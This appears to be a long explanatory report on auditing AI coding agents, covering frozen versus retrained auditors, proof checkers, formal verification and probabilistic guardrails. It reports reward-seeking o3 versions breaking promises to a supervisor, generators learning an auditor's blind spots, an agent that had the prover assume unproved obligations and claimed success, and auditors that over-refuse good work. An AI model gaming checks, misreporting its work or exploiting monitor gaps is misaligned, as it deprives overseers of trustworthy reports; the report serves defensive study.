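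Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over users'. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions did this more strongly than earlier ones.

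The team then used the same method to study honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

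Before it read any documents, the later version broke its promise about 87% of the time. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty depended on that belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that such behaviour may not last if the model realises that nobody is monitoring it.

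A reward-seeking generator might therefore be careful about whatever it expects the auditor to check and careless about the rest. This would be especially a problem with a frozen auditor, because what it overlooks stays the same. The generator could learn what the auditor overlooks without ever receiving a verdict. In the experiment, documents alone changed the model's behaviour, and public documentation and users' complaints about an auditor may enter the training text of later generators. Their effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, because each copy there read about 20 million tokens on a single subject.

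The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. It is only indirect evidence about auditors, because the documents described a grader used in training, and no auditor screened the model's actions before they took effect. The tested versions also lacked the safety training that a developer would normally add before release.

### Replacing or retraining the auditor

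The simplest remedy is to replace the auditor regularly. Suppose an auditor's miss rate is 7% when it goes into service and rises by one percentage point a month. The rate will average 8.5% if the company replaces the auditor every three months, and 13% if it does so once a year. But each replacement needs testing and can introduce new misses, as the revision of auto mode did.

Replacement works well against drift, because a newer model has usually seen newer code. It does less against optimisation pressure if the new auditor learned from the same labels, since it may have the same weaknesses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of new labels. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model *k* times over a total distance *d*, true quality rises by

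*βd* log *k*

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

Joint training goes further and updates the auditor whenever the generator changes. This worked better than a frozen checker in *RLAC* and in the mathematics study. It also helped on creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026). A critic with 8 billion weights, trained to help one particular generator, outperformed a general-purpose critic with 120 billion, and updating it alongside the generator improved the results again. A smaller auditor that keeps learning may therefore be more useful than a larger one that doesn't, though a critic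 that suggests improvements has a different job from an auditor that has to stop harm.

Joint training gives up the main benefits of a fixed auditor, because the generator's output now influences the auditor's weights. The danger is greatest when the two share weights. In Chen and Pan's experiment, a judge that shared weights with the generator got worse at telling good images from bad ones, purely as a side effect of the generator's training. Its score on a fixed set of test pairs fell from 0.81 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while the frozen judge's score stayed the same. Joint training also needs a reliable source of truth. When the *RLAC* team replaced the validator's answers with random ones in the biography task, the model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

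That source of truth can be a modest number of outside labels. Chen and Pan had outside raters score one image in 16, mainly those on which the model's current judge gave a much higher score than an earlier, locked copy. The resulting generator did significantly better on two image benchmarks than one trained with outside scores for every image. The locked judge accounts for some of the improvement, since it still scored the other images and could do so in more detail. A company could do something similar with code by asking engineers to review a small sample of the allowed changes, favoring those on which an old and a new auditor disagree.

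Labels become less valuable as they accumulate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best true quality a generator can reach grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the KL from the starting model. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger model. If the number of labels is the limit, doubling it from 300,000 increases √log *M* by less than 3%. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, optimising further brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

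This result applies to labels collected in advance, without knowing where the generator will later go wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to study labels chosen in response to the generator. Chen and Pan found that choosing which images to label worked better than labelling a fixed share, which suggests that labels chosen this way are more useful.

### Keeping the old auditor beside the new one

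Instead of retiring the old auditor, a company can keep it running and let either auditor block an action. Provided the old one gives consistent verdicts, this prevents the new one from letting through anything that the old one would have caught. The cost is more false alarms. Suppose the old auditor has a recall of 70%, the new one has a recall of 85%, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate |
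|---|---|---|
| New auditor alone | 85% | 1% |
| Either may block, errors independent | 95.5% | 2% |
| Either may block, errors overlap completely | 85% | 1% |

A real pair would probably fall between the last two rows, since models tend to make similar mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the independent pair would have a precision of about 5%, compared with 8% for the new auditor alone.

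If the company never retired old auditors, false alarms would accumulate. Ten auditors with independent errors and a false-positive rate of 1% each would together block nearly 10% of sound actions. The older ones would also raise more false alarms as unfamiliar tools spread. The company could limit this by keeping only the previous auditor alongside the current one and giving the older one a smaller role, such as sending suspicious actions to a person for review. If developers train a generator on the combined verdicts, the pair becomes another fixed judge, though probably a harder one to exploit.

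### Who vets the replacement

To decide whether a new auditor is better, the company needs test cases with reliable answers. If the company takes the answers from the old auditor, the new one will score best by repeating the old one's mistakes. If the generator writes the cases, they may leave out faults that the generator doesn't detect. The answers therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as people, deterministic checks or records of real incidents.

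Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind for models that drive cars and guide robots in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (2026). They train the driving model on one judge's scores but measure its progress with a separate judge that compares its reasoning with people's annotations. If the training judge's scores rise without a matching rise in the separate judge's scores, or if progress stalls, experts help revise the training judge. Every case from earlier revisions stays in the test set, so the team can check that a new judge hasn't lost an ability the old one had. The experts can also correct their own earlier answers.

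The results support using more than one measure. After training with the first judge, a driving model's reasoning score on the separate measure rose from 60.6 to 67.3, but its predictions of the car's path became slightly less accurate. With the third judge, the reasoning score rose to 71.6 and the path predictions were slightly better than before training. The changes in path accuracy were only a few centimetres, on an average error of about two metres, so they may be due to chance.

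For code, the people who vet the auditor should also keep some test cases secret from its developers, as Apollo Research did when it tested auto mode. Even secret cases become less reliable if a company uses them to choose among many candidates. If ten new auditors all have a true recall of 80%, and the company tests each on a different sample of 100 harmful actions, the best will score about 86% by luck alone. This is optimisation pressure again, with the test set as the proxy. The company can get an unbiased figure by retesting the winner on cases it didn't use to make the choice.

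## Proof checkers and other fixed programs that need not match the author's ability

A company has to test every new auditor model because the model's judgements can be wrong. If the generator must instead formally prove that its code meets a stated property, the overseer only has to check the proof. A small program called a proof checker can do this by comparing each step with a fixed list of rules. The generator may be far more capable than the checker, because skill at finding proofs can't make an invalid step valid.

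Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The overseer also doesn't have to search for faults, because the generator supplies a certificate to check, just as multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051.

### Proof-carrying code

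George Necula set out the method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), for people who want to run programs from sources they have no reason to trust. Suppose a generator writes a program that adds up an array *a*, a row of *n* numbers in positions 0 to *n* − 1:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A read outside the array would reach some other part of memory, which could crash the program or expose a secret. To rule this out, the company and the generator go through five steps:

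1. The company writes a safety policy. Here it has one rule, that a program may read a[*k*] only if 0 ≤ *k* and *k* < *n*.
2. The generator writes the program and adds an invariant, a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is *i* ≥ 0.
3. An ordinary program on the company's side goes through the code and lists the conditions under which it obeys the policy.
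4. The generator proves those conditions and attaches the proof to the code.
5. The checker confirms that the proof is valid and establishes exactly those conditions. Only then does the code run.

For this program there are three conditions:

| Point in the program | Condition | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 ≥ 0 | Arithmetic |
| Reading a[*i*] | If *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < *n* | The conclusion repeats the assumptions |
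| End of each pass | If *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *i* + 1 ≥ 0 | Adding 1 to a number that isn't negative |

Suppose the generator makes a common mistake and writes "while i <= n". The condition for the read becomes "if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* ≤ *n*, then *i* < *n*", which is false when *i* equals *n*. A false statement has no valid proof, so the checker will reject this program however capable its author is.

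Choosing the invariant takes most of the ingenuity and can be very hard for a complicated loop. The company doesn't have to trust the generator's choice, because the conditions before the loop and at the end of each pass test it. The company also doesn't have to protect the code on its way to the checker. If someone alters the program after the generator has proved it, the conditions may change. Either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy.

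A correct checker rejects every program that violates its policy, so its recall against that policy is 100% for any generator, present or future. Its only errors are false positives, where it rejects a safe program that lacks an acceptable proof. It can also be small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

### Bytecode and eBPF verifiers

Ordinary computers have used related fixed checkers for decades. Java programs usually reach a computer as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine. Java's bytecode verifier checks that every instruction will receive data of the right type and that no jump leads outside the code. Since 2006, Java compilers have been able to attach a table of the types to expect where different paths through the program meet, so the verifier can confirm the types in a single pass instead of working them out. The table serves the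 same purpose as Necula's loop invariant. The verifier doesn't prove that array reads stay in bounds, so Java checks each index while the program runs.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses a stricter checker. It can load small programs in a format called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A bad memory access in the kernel could crash the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier checks each program first. It follows the possible paths, tracks the range of values each variable could have, and rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access is in bounds and that the program ends. It also rejects any program it hasn't finished checking after processing a million instructions.

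The checker refuses some safe programs. For example, a programmer may know that every packet on a network has at least 40 bytes, but the checker will still refuse a program that reads byte 30 without first checking that this byte lies before the end of the packet, because nothing else in the code shows that the read is safe. Programmers learn to add these checks so that their programs pass.

The eBPF verifier receives no proof, so it has to find the argument for safety itself. As a result, it has grown to more than 20,000 lines of code, and researchers have repeatedly found errors in it. In 2020, an error in how it tracked the range of certain numbers let an unsafe program take control of the machine. Necula's method allows a much simpler checker because whoever supplies the code also supplies the proof.

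### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, applies the same rule to a system that rewrites itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own program and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. One part of the machine searches for proofs, and the machine may carry out a rewrite only after that part proves that making the change now leads to higher expected utility than continuing to search. This comparison prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one.

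Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because it is extremely hard to prove that a complicated change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after it, uses test scores instead of a proof.

A Gödel machine may also rewrite its own proof checker, so the checker isn't a fixed overseer. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes such a rewrite hard to justify, because a consistent logic that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The machine therefore can't prove in general that whatever a successor proves in the same logic will be true. A checker that the system can't modify avoids this problem, because the system never has to justify replacing it.

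### Ada/SPARK code with a prover as judge

Programmers have rarely used formal proof because writing the proofs took so much work. AI systems can now do most of it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove turned each program into proof obligations, like the three conditions in the array example, and passed them to automatic solvers. When an obligation failed, the agent received an error message, often with a counterexample, and revised its work. Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

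The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved obligations, about a tenth of which belong to a component that people wrote. It includes encryption routines and programs for secure communication. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. The estimate of a 40-fold time saving depends on this one comparison.

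Partway through, Philipp switched the generator from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. The quality of the work did not noticeably change. The switch also didn't change what a proof meant, whereas a company using a model auditor would have to measure the auditor's recall again after changing the generator.

GNATprove proved more about some parts of the collection than others. For several standard routines, including the AES cipher, it proved that the code computes the right function, as defined by a mathematical model. For the main communication programs and all the newer encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reads outside an array or numbers too large for their storage, so an encryption routine could pass even if it returned every message unencrypted.

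The agents also took advantage of what the prover left unchecked. In an early project, an agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but the agent later excluded parts of the code from proof altogether. Some exclusions are legitimate, so a simple automatic rule wasn't enough and a person had to review them. Optimisation pressure can therefore lead a generator to prove a weaker statement, or to prove it about less of the code, even though it can't make a false statement provable.

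GNATprove is also a much larger program than the checker in Necula's design, and it accepts most of the solvers' answers without requiring a proof that a small checker could confirm. When the solvers failed on two obligations, the agent wrote proofs in Isabelle, whose small core checks each step.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest project of this kind so far started from existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

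OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests software libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the programs built from 239 of these entry points exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

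The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only try a tiny fraction of them. The proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, gives their length as about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof system that checked them. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

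The specifications were generated automatically from the existing fuzz tests, so Claude couldn't make its task easier by choosing a weaker property. If a program contained a fault, no proof was possible until someone fixed it. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, could write past the end of a memory buffer.

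The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the 123 libraries that the entry points never reach, or other programs that call the libraries differently. It also doesn't establish that the output is right, since a library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would satisfy the property. In a separate result, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method meets its published standard, a proof that covers correctness as well as crashes.

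Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of a compiled x86 program under Linux. Its makers believe it is the first such proof to be published. They also used AI models, with guidance from human experts.

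### Rice's theorem and the refusal of good programs

A better checker could accept more of the safe programs that today's checkers refuse, but Rice's theorem implies that it could never accept all of them. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, unless all programs have that property or none do.

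Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which also works for an everyday harm such as deleting customers' records. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete the records. For any program *M*, we could write a script that runs *M* in a sandbox and then deletes the records. The script would delete them if and only if *M* halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether *M* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker exists.

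The theorem concerns only what programs do. A checker can easily decide whether a program's text has fewer than 100 lines or contains a delete command.

A checker that always answers and never passes a bad program must refuse some good ones. If it also passed every good program, it would decide the property correctly in every case, which is impossible. It must refuse infinitely many good programs, because if the number were finite, a programmer could add those programs as exceptions and get a perfect checker.

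Infinitely many refusals may still matter little in practice. The theorem doesn't establish what share of useful programs a checker has to refuse, and the refused ones might be programs nobody would want to write. A refused program often has an equivalent that passes, as with the extra comparison in eBPF. Philipp's agents completed every module they attempted, though for most modules the property was only the absence of run-time errors.

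Rice's theorem no longer applies if a company limits running time and input size, but trying every input can still take far too long, as with the clean-up script that had 100 settings. A practical checker therefore has to reject some safe programs.

### A conservative auditor that refuses too much

A fixed check can reject so much that little useful work remains. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system for unattended agents, which sometimes report success without having achieved it. A language model first turns the user's goal into a plan whose steps each end with a test that the computer can run. The agent may report success only after those tests pass.

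The plan could still test for the wrong thing. In one case the goal asked for a file called "hello.py" and the plan tested for "hellopy.py". Deng therefore added a static auditor, a 61-line script that compares the plan with the goal before the work starts. For example, it checks that every Python file named in the goal appears in the plan or its definition of success. It does not check the code.

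On seven tasks with a weak model, the script had this effect:

| | Correct successes | False successes | Stopped without claiming success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the static auditor | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| With the static auditor | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The script blocked six of the seven plans, and the agent ran out of time on the other. Deng calls the script over-conservative because it blocks every visible mismatch, including some that would have done no harm. A later version added a language model as a second auditor. In a trial of 35 runs, the two auditors together blocked seven that would have produced a correct result.

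In a larger test of 1,050 runs, the combined system falsely claimed success 10 times, compared with 263 times for a similar system that didn't enforce its tests. It also had only 85 correct successes, compared with 293. The auditors stopped 866 runs before the agent did any work.

All ten false claims came from the strongest of the three models tested. The weaker two rarely produced anything plausible enough to pass. The script's many refusals didn't provide the guarantee a proof would have, because the script compares words and can't tell whether passing the tests would achieve the goal. By Rice's theorem, a checker that never passes a bad program must refuse some good ones, but a checker that refuses many good programs can still pass bad ones.

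### The argument that general systems are unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can build a verifier for the safety of general AI systems that is always right, always answers and is fast enough to use. Gumbau Mezquita then considers several ways around this limit and rejects each.

Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check any single machine exhaustively, but the search may take far too long. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds for all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita takes these structures to include every configuration that a self-modifying system might move into.

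Another approach is to verify the system again as it changes. The paper uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always decide in advance whether a system's next change to itself will preserve a safety property.

The remaining option is to use another AI system as the overseer. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker overseer has blind spots, and that an equally capable one is just as impossible to verify as the system it oversees.

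*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws a different conclusion from the same theorem. Although no one can verify an arbitrary system, developers can build a system from parts they have already proved safe, in a way that guarantees that it halts. Gumbau Mezquita answers that this solves the problem only for one fixed system, and that a general system won't stay fixed.

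For a gate that checks code, the reply by Melo and colleagues is stronger, because the gate can reject any code that arrives without a proof, just as a customer can return a program that might never halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a checker can be fast but objects that the system loses generality, because it can't carry out safe actions whose proofs are too long. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work the gate would reject, which no theorem settles.

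The claim that a weaker overseer must have blind spots also doesn't apply to proof checkers. The paper defines a bounded verifier as one that observes what a system does on a finite set of inputs, and shows that a system can behave well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. A proof checker instead reads the code. In the array example, the three short conditions cover arrays of every length, and the checker never runs the program.

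A similar argument applies to systems that change. If the first version of a program has the required property, and the gate accepts a change only with a proof that the new version has it too, every later version will have it. The gate doesn't need to predict which changes the generator will propose, but it must block each change until the proof passes, and the generator must not be able to tamper with it.

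The unverifiability argument is stronger against the more ambitious goal of certifying the generator itself. A proof about a program establishes nothing about the model that wrote it, or about the advice the model gives to the people who choose what to prove.

### What a valid proof leaves open

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, reported that Claude had turned part of Anthropic's software into formal descriptions and produced 16 bug fixes in the process. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) agrees that the bugs were real, but points out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in the remaining work being difficult, but Philipp's project supports them.

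The FrodoKEM code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof obligation passed, but published test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In a program for the SSH protocol, the agent swapped two items in the procedure for making encryption keys. The proofs passed again, and the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the two items, so no proof obligation covered it.

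A program can also do harm that its formal model can't express. For example, how long an encryption routine takes may reveal part of the secret key, but a proof that the routine gives the right output doesn't cover timing. Philipp measured the timing with separate tools, which gives evidence but not proof. Similarly, if a model treats numbers as unlimited in size, a proof can be valid while the program fails on a processor where very large sums wrap round to negative values.

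Philipp's proofs describe source code, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from it, so a compiler bug could undo the guarantee. Proofs about compiled code remove this risk, which is one reason Leip and colleagues work at that level. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of the processor and the operating system. A fixed proof system can therefore also go out of date, because although the rules of logic stay the same, someone has to update the model when a new processor or operating system behaves differently.

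The software that a proof relies on can also be faulty. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the proof system and programming language used to build it. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of what appears to be the same test, which found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One came from a missing specification and allowed an attacker to disable the program. The other was the overflow, in supporting code that every proof had assumed to be correct. The code Lean generated from the verified program contained no out-of-bounds reads, and both Claude and the fuzzing tool had great difficulty finding any errors.

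Neither bug was in the part of Lean that checks proofs. An error there would be worse because it could let the checker accept a false statement, and a capable generator that tried many proofs might come across the error. A company can reduce this risk by also running the proof through a checker written by different people.

### Models that judge the specification

Someone still has to decide whether the specification states what the user wants. Experts can write a general property such as "never crashes" once and apply it to thousands of programs, so the property, the model of the machine and the checker can all stay fixed. However, when a user asks a generator to tidy up a project, it could prove that its script deletes only the branches on a certain list, but it could not prove that the user wanted those branches deleted.

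People can keep this decision for themselves. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had agents prove memory safety for parts of a widely used compression library. The agents wrote the proofs, using 1,595 sessions for one main function, and Rocq checked them. People retained authority over the specifications and the formal models. But if generators start producing specifications as fast as they now produce code, people will have the same difficulty keeping up.

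*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote programs, specifications and proofs for 164 standard programming tasks. Ordinary programs checked the proofs, and an AI auditor judged whether each specification was adequate. The reported success on all 164 tasks, after two repairs, is a count of the auditor's final verdicts.

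The researchers also tested the auditor directly on 12 pairs of packages. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof. One package in each pair was sound, and the researchers had planted a defect in the other. All 24 proofs passed. In one defective package, an added rule skipped the faulty part of the program and asserted the right result.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 76%. Its recall may also be lower on real defects than on planted ones, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the programs and specifications in the main study and could overlook its own mistakes.

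Ordinary programs can catch some inadequate specifications. In another of the team's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna had to specify a program that adds numbers in a loop. In two of three attempts, each with different guidance, it proved a claim only for inputs of zero or less. The proof was valid, but a deterministic check rejected the specification because the claim didn't cover all the inputs on a required list. The check doesn't need to be as capable as the generator, but someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the list.

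## How much to rely on the auditor

Most commands that a coding agent proposes come without a formal proof, so a company has to decide how much to rely on an auditor that is sometimes wrong. The answer depends on how often the auditor makes mistakes and how much harm they would do.

### The expected-harm rule

A simple rule is to allow an action if

*B* > *pH*

where *B* is the expected benefit of the action, *p* the probability that it does harm and *H* the size of that harm. The product *pH* is the expected harm. The highest acceptable probability of harm is therefore *B*/*H*.

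Suppose a generator proposes two actions, each with a 1% probability of doing harm. The first is to rewrite a settings file, which would save a programmer five minutes. If the edit is wrong, the programmer will need 20 minutes to notice and restore the old version. The second is to delete a database that appears to be an unused copy. This would save an hour of maintenance, but if the database is actually the production one serving live customers, deleting it would do damage equivalent to 10,000 hours of work.

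| | Reversible edit | Deletion of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Size of the harm | 20 minutes | 10,000 hours |
| Expected harm at 1% | 12 seconds | 100 hours |
| Highest acceptable probability | 25% | 0.01% |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

An auditor that applied the same probability limit to every action would either let the deletion through if the limit were above 1% or stop a harmless edit if it were below 1%.

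Anthropic graded past sessions for harm on a scale that could help set different limits. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Claude Code in effect sets the limit at zero for sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Its auditor is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The auditor still has to recognise such commands.

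The rule also shows how much to trust an "allow". Suppose the 1% is the probability of harm before the audit, and the auditor has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, as Anthropic's had in March. If it allows the deletion, the probability of harm falls to about 0.17%, which is still 17 times the 0.01% limit. To get below that limit, the auditor would need a recall of about 99% on such deletions. To establish that recall with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the auditor on about 300 dangerous deletions and see it catch every one, whereas Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach of all kinds.

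The benefit in the rule is only what the company would lose by blocking the action. If the generator could archive the database first and delete it a month later, deleting it immediately would gain almost nothing, so even a tiny probability of harm would be a good reason to block it.

### A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

The probability is the hardest part of the rule to obtain. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a check, which they call a guardrail, that would estimate this probability before an AI system's output takes effect and block any action for which it exceeds a limit.

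*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of an action using the most pessimistic theory of the world that is still plausible. It assumes that one of the candidate theories is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts of harm fails if most of the theories disagree with the right one. The most pessimistic forecast is never lower than the right one, but if the guardrail relied on it, a single absurd theory could block every action.

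Suppose the database is called "orders_old". One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that nobody uses it, so deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that a monthly billing program still reads it, so deleting it has a 95% chance of doing harm. The weighted average chance of harm is 9.6%, but the cautious guardrail uses 95%.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail gives each one a prior probability and updates it as data arrives, which produces a posterior probability. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at every step:

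true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This requires *α* to be smaller than *δ* times the prior of the true theory. If that prior is 1% and the company accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, *α* must be below 0.05%. The guardrail must then account for theories with posteriors as low as about 1 in 2,000. If the prior is one in a million, that threshold falls to 1 in 20 million, and some of the theories included would predict disaster from almost anything.

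The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that a computer can work out the posteriors, and that someone has defined harm well enough for each theory to predict it. Nobody has shown how to meet these conditions for ordinary software. The paper lists several open problems, including how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of risk and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in it. The loophole problem also applies to a frozen auditor when a generator is optimised against it.

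The researchers tried the guardrail on a simulated game with ten slot machines, where a payout above a set amount caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every move, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rejected very few moves and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

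Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of explosion per move. Over 25 moves at 10% each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. A limit on each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk, which matters for a coding agent that takes thousands of actions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a kind of AI system, called Scientist AI, that would make the estimates. It would be non-agentic: it would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own, and so no reason to approve harmful code. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was too high. Until such a system exists, they suggest adapting ordinary language models, which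 they say are not perfectly reliable. They leave open whether even the full system could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

A further paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, addresses the danger that the predictor itself turns out to have hidden aims. Its central result is that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

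Before training favours some predictors over others, a certain share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. *R* is the largest of these shares, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them. It expects a small *C* mainly because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Observations from deployment can be used only in a later training run, so each version stays fixed while in use, like a frozen auditor.

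The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or planted instructions. This gap is serious for code because an auditor with no aims of its own can still misread a command. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, also describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so there are no results yet on how well Scientist AI audits code.

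Researchers have tested guardrails built from ordinary language models that predict consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a model predict what each action would lead to and sent risky actions back to the agent for revision. On office-style digital tasks, all four agents followed the safety rules better, but two of them also completed clearly less work (scores out of 100):

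| Agent | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, with guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Running agents with the guardrail used about six times as many tokens as running them without it. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and barely changed for the other two models. The guardrail's predictions became less reliable further into the future, and they could miss many risky actions even when most predictions were right. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider.

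*AgentGuard*, a guardrail for coding agents, also had drawbacks. Reviewers compared 300 runs with and without it, and *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that the guardrail prevented harmful behaviour in 129. In 55 runs the agent left harmless work unfinished, and in seven the guardrail led to harmful behaviour that hadn't occurred without it.

### What the companies say about their own auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe limits to what their auditors can do. Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and that they don't expect auditors of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Auto-review also offers no protection against a model that hides its aims, because the model could write a harmless-looking request. They therefore recommend also monitoring the generator in other ways, including by reading its written reasoning.

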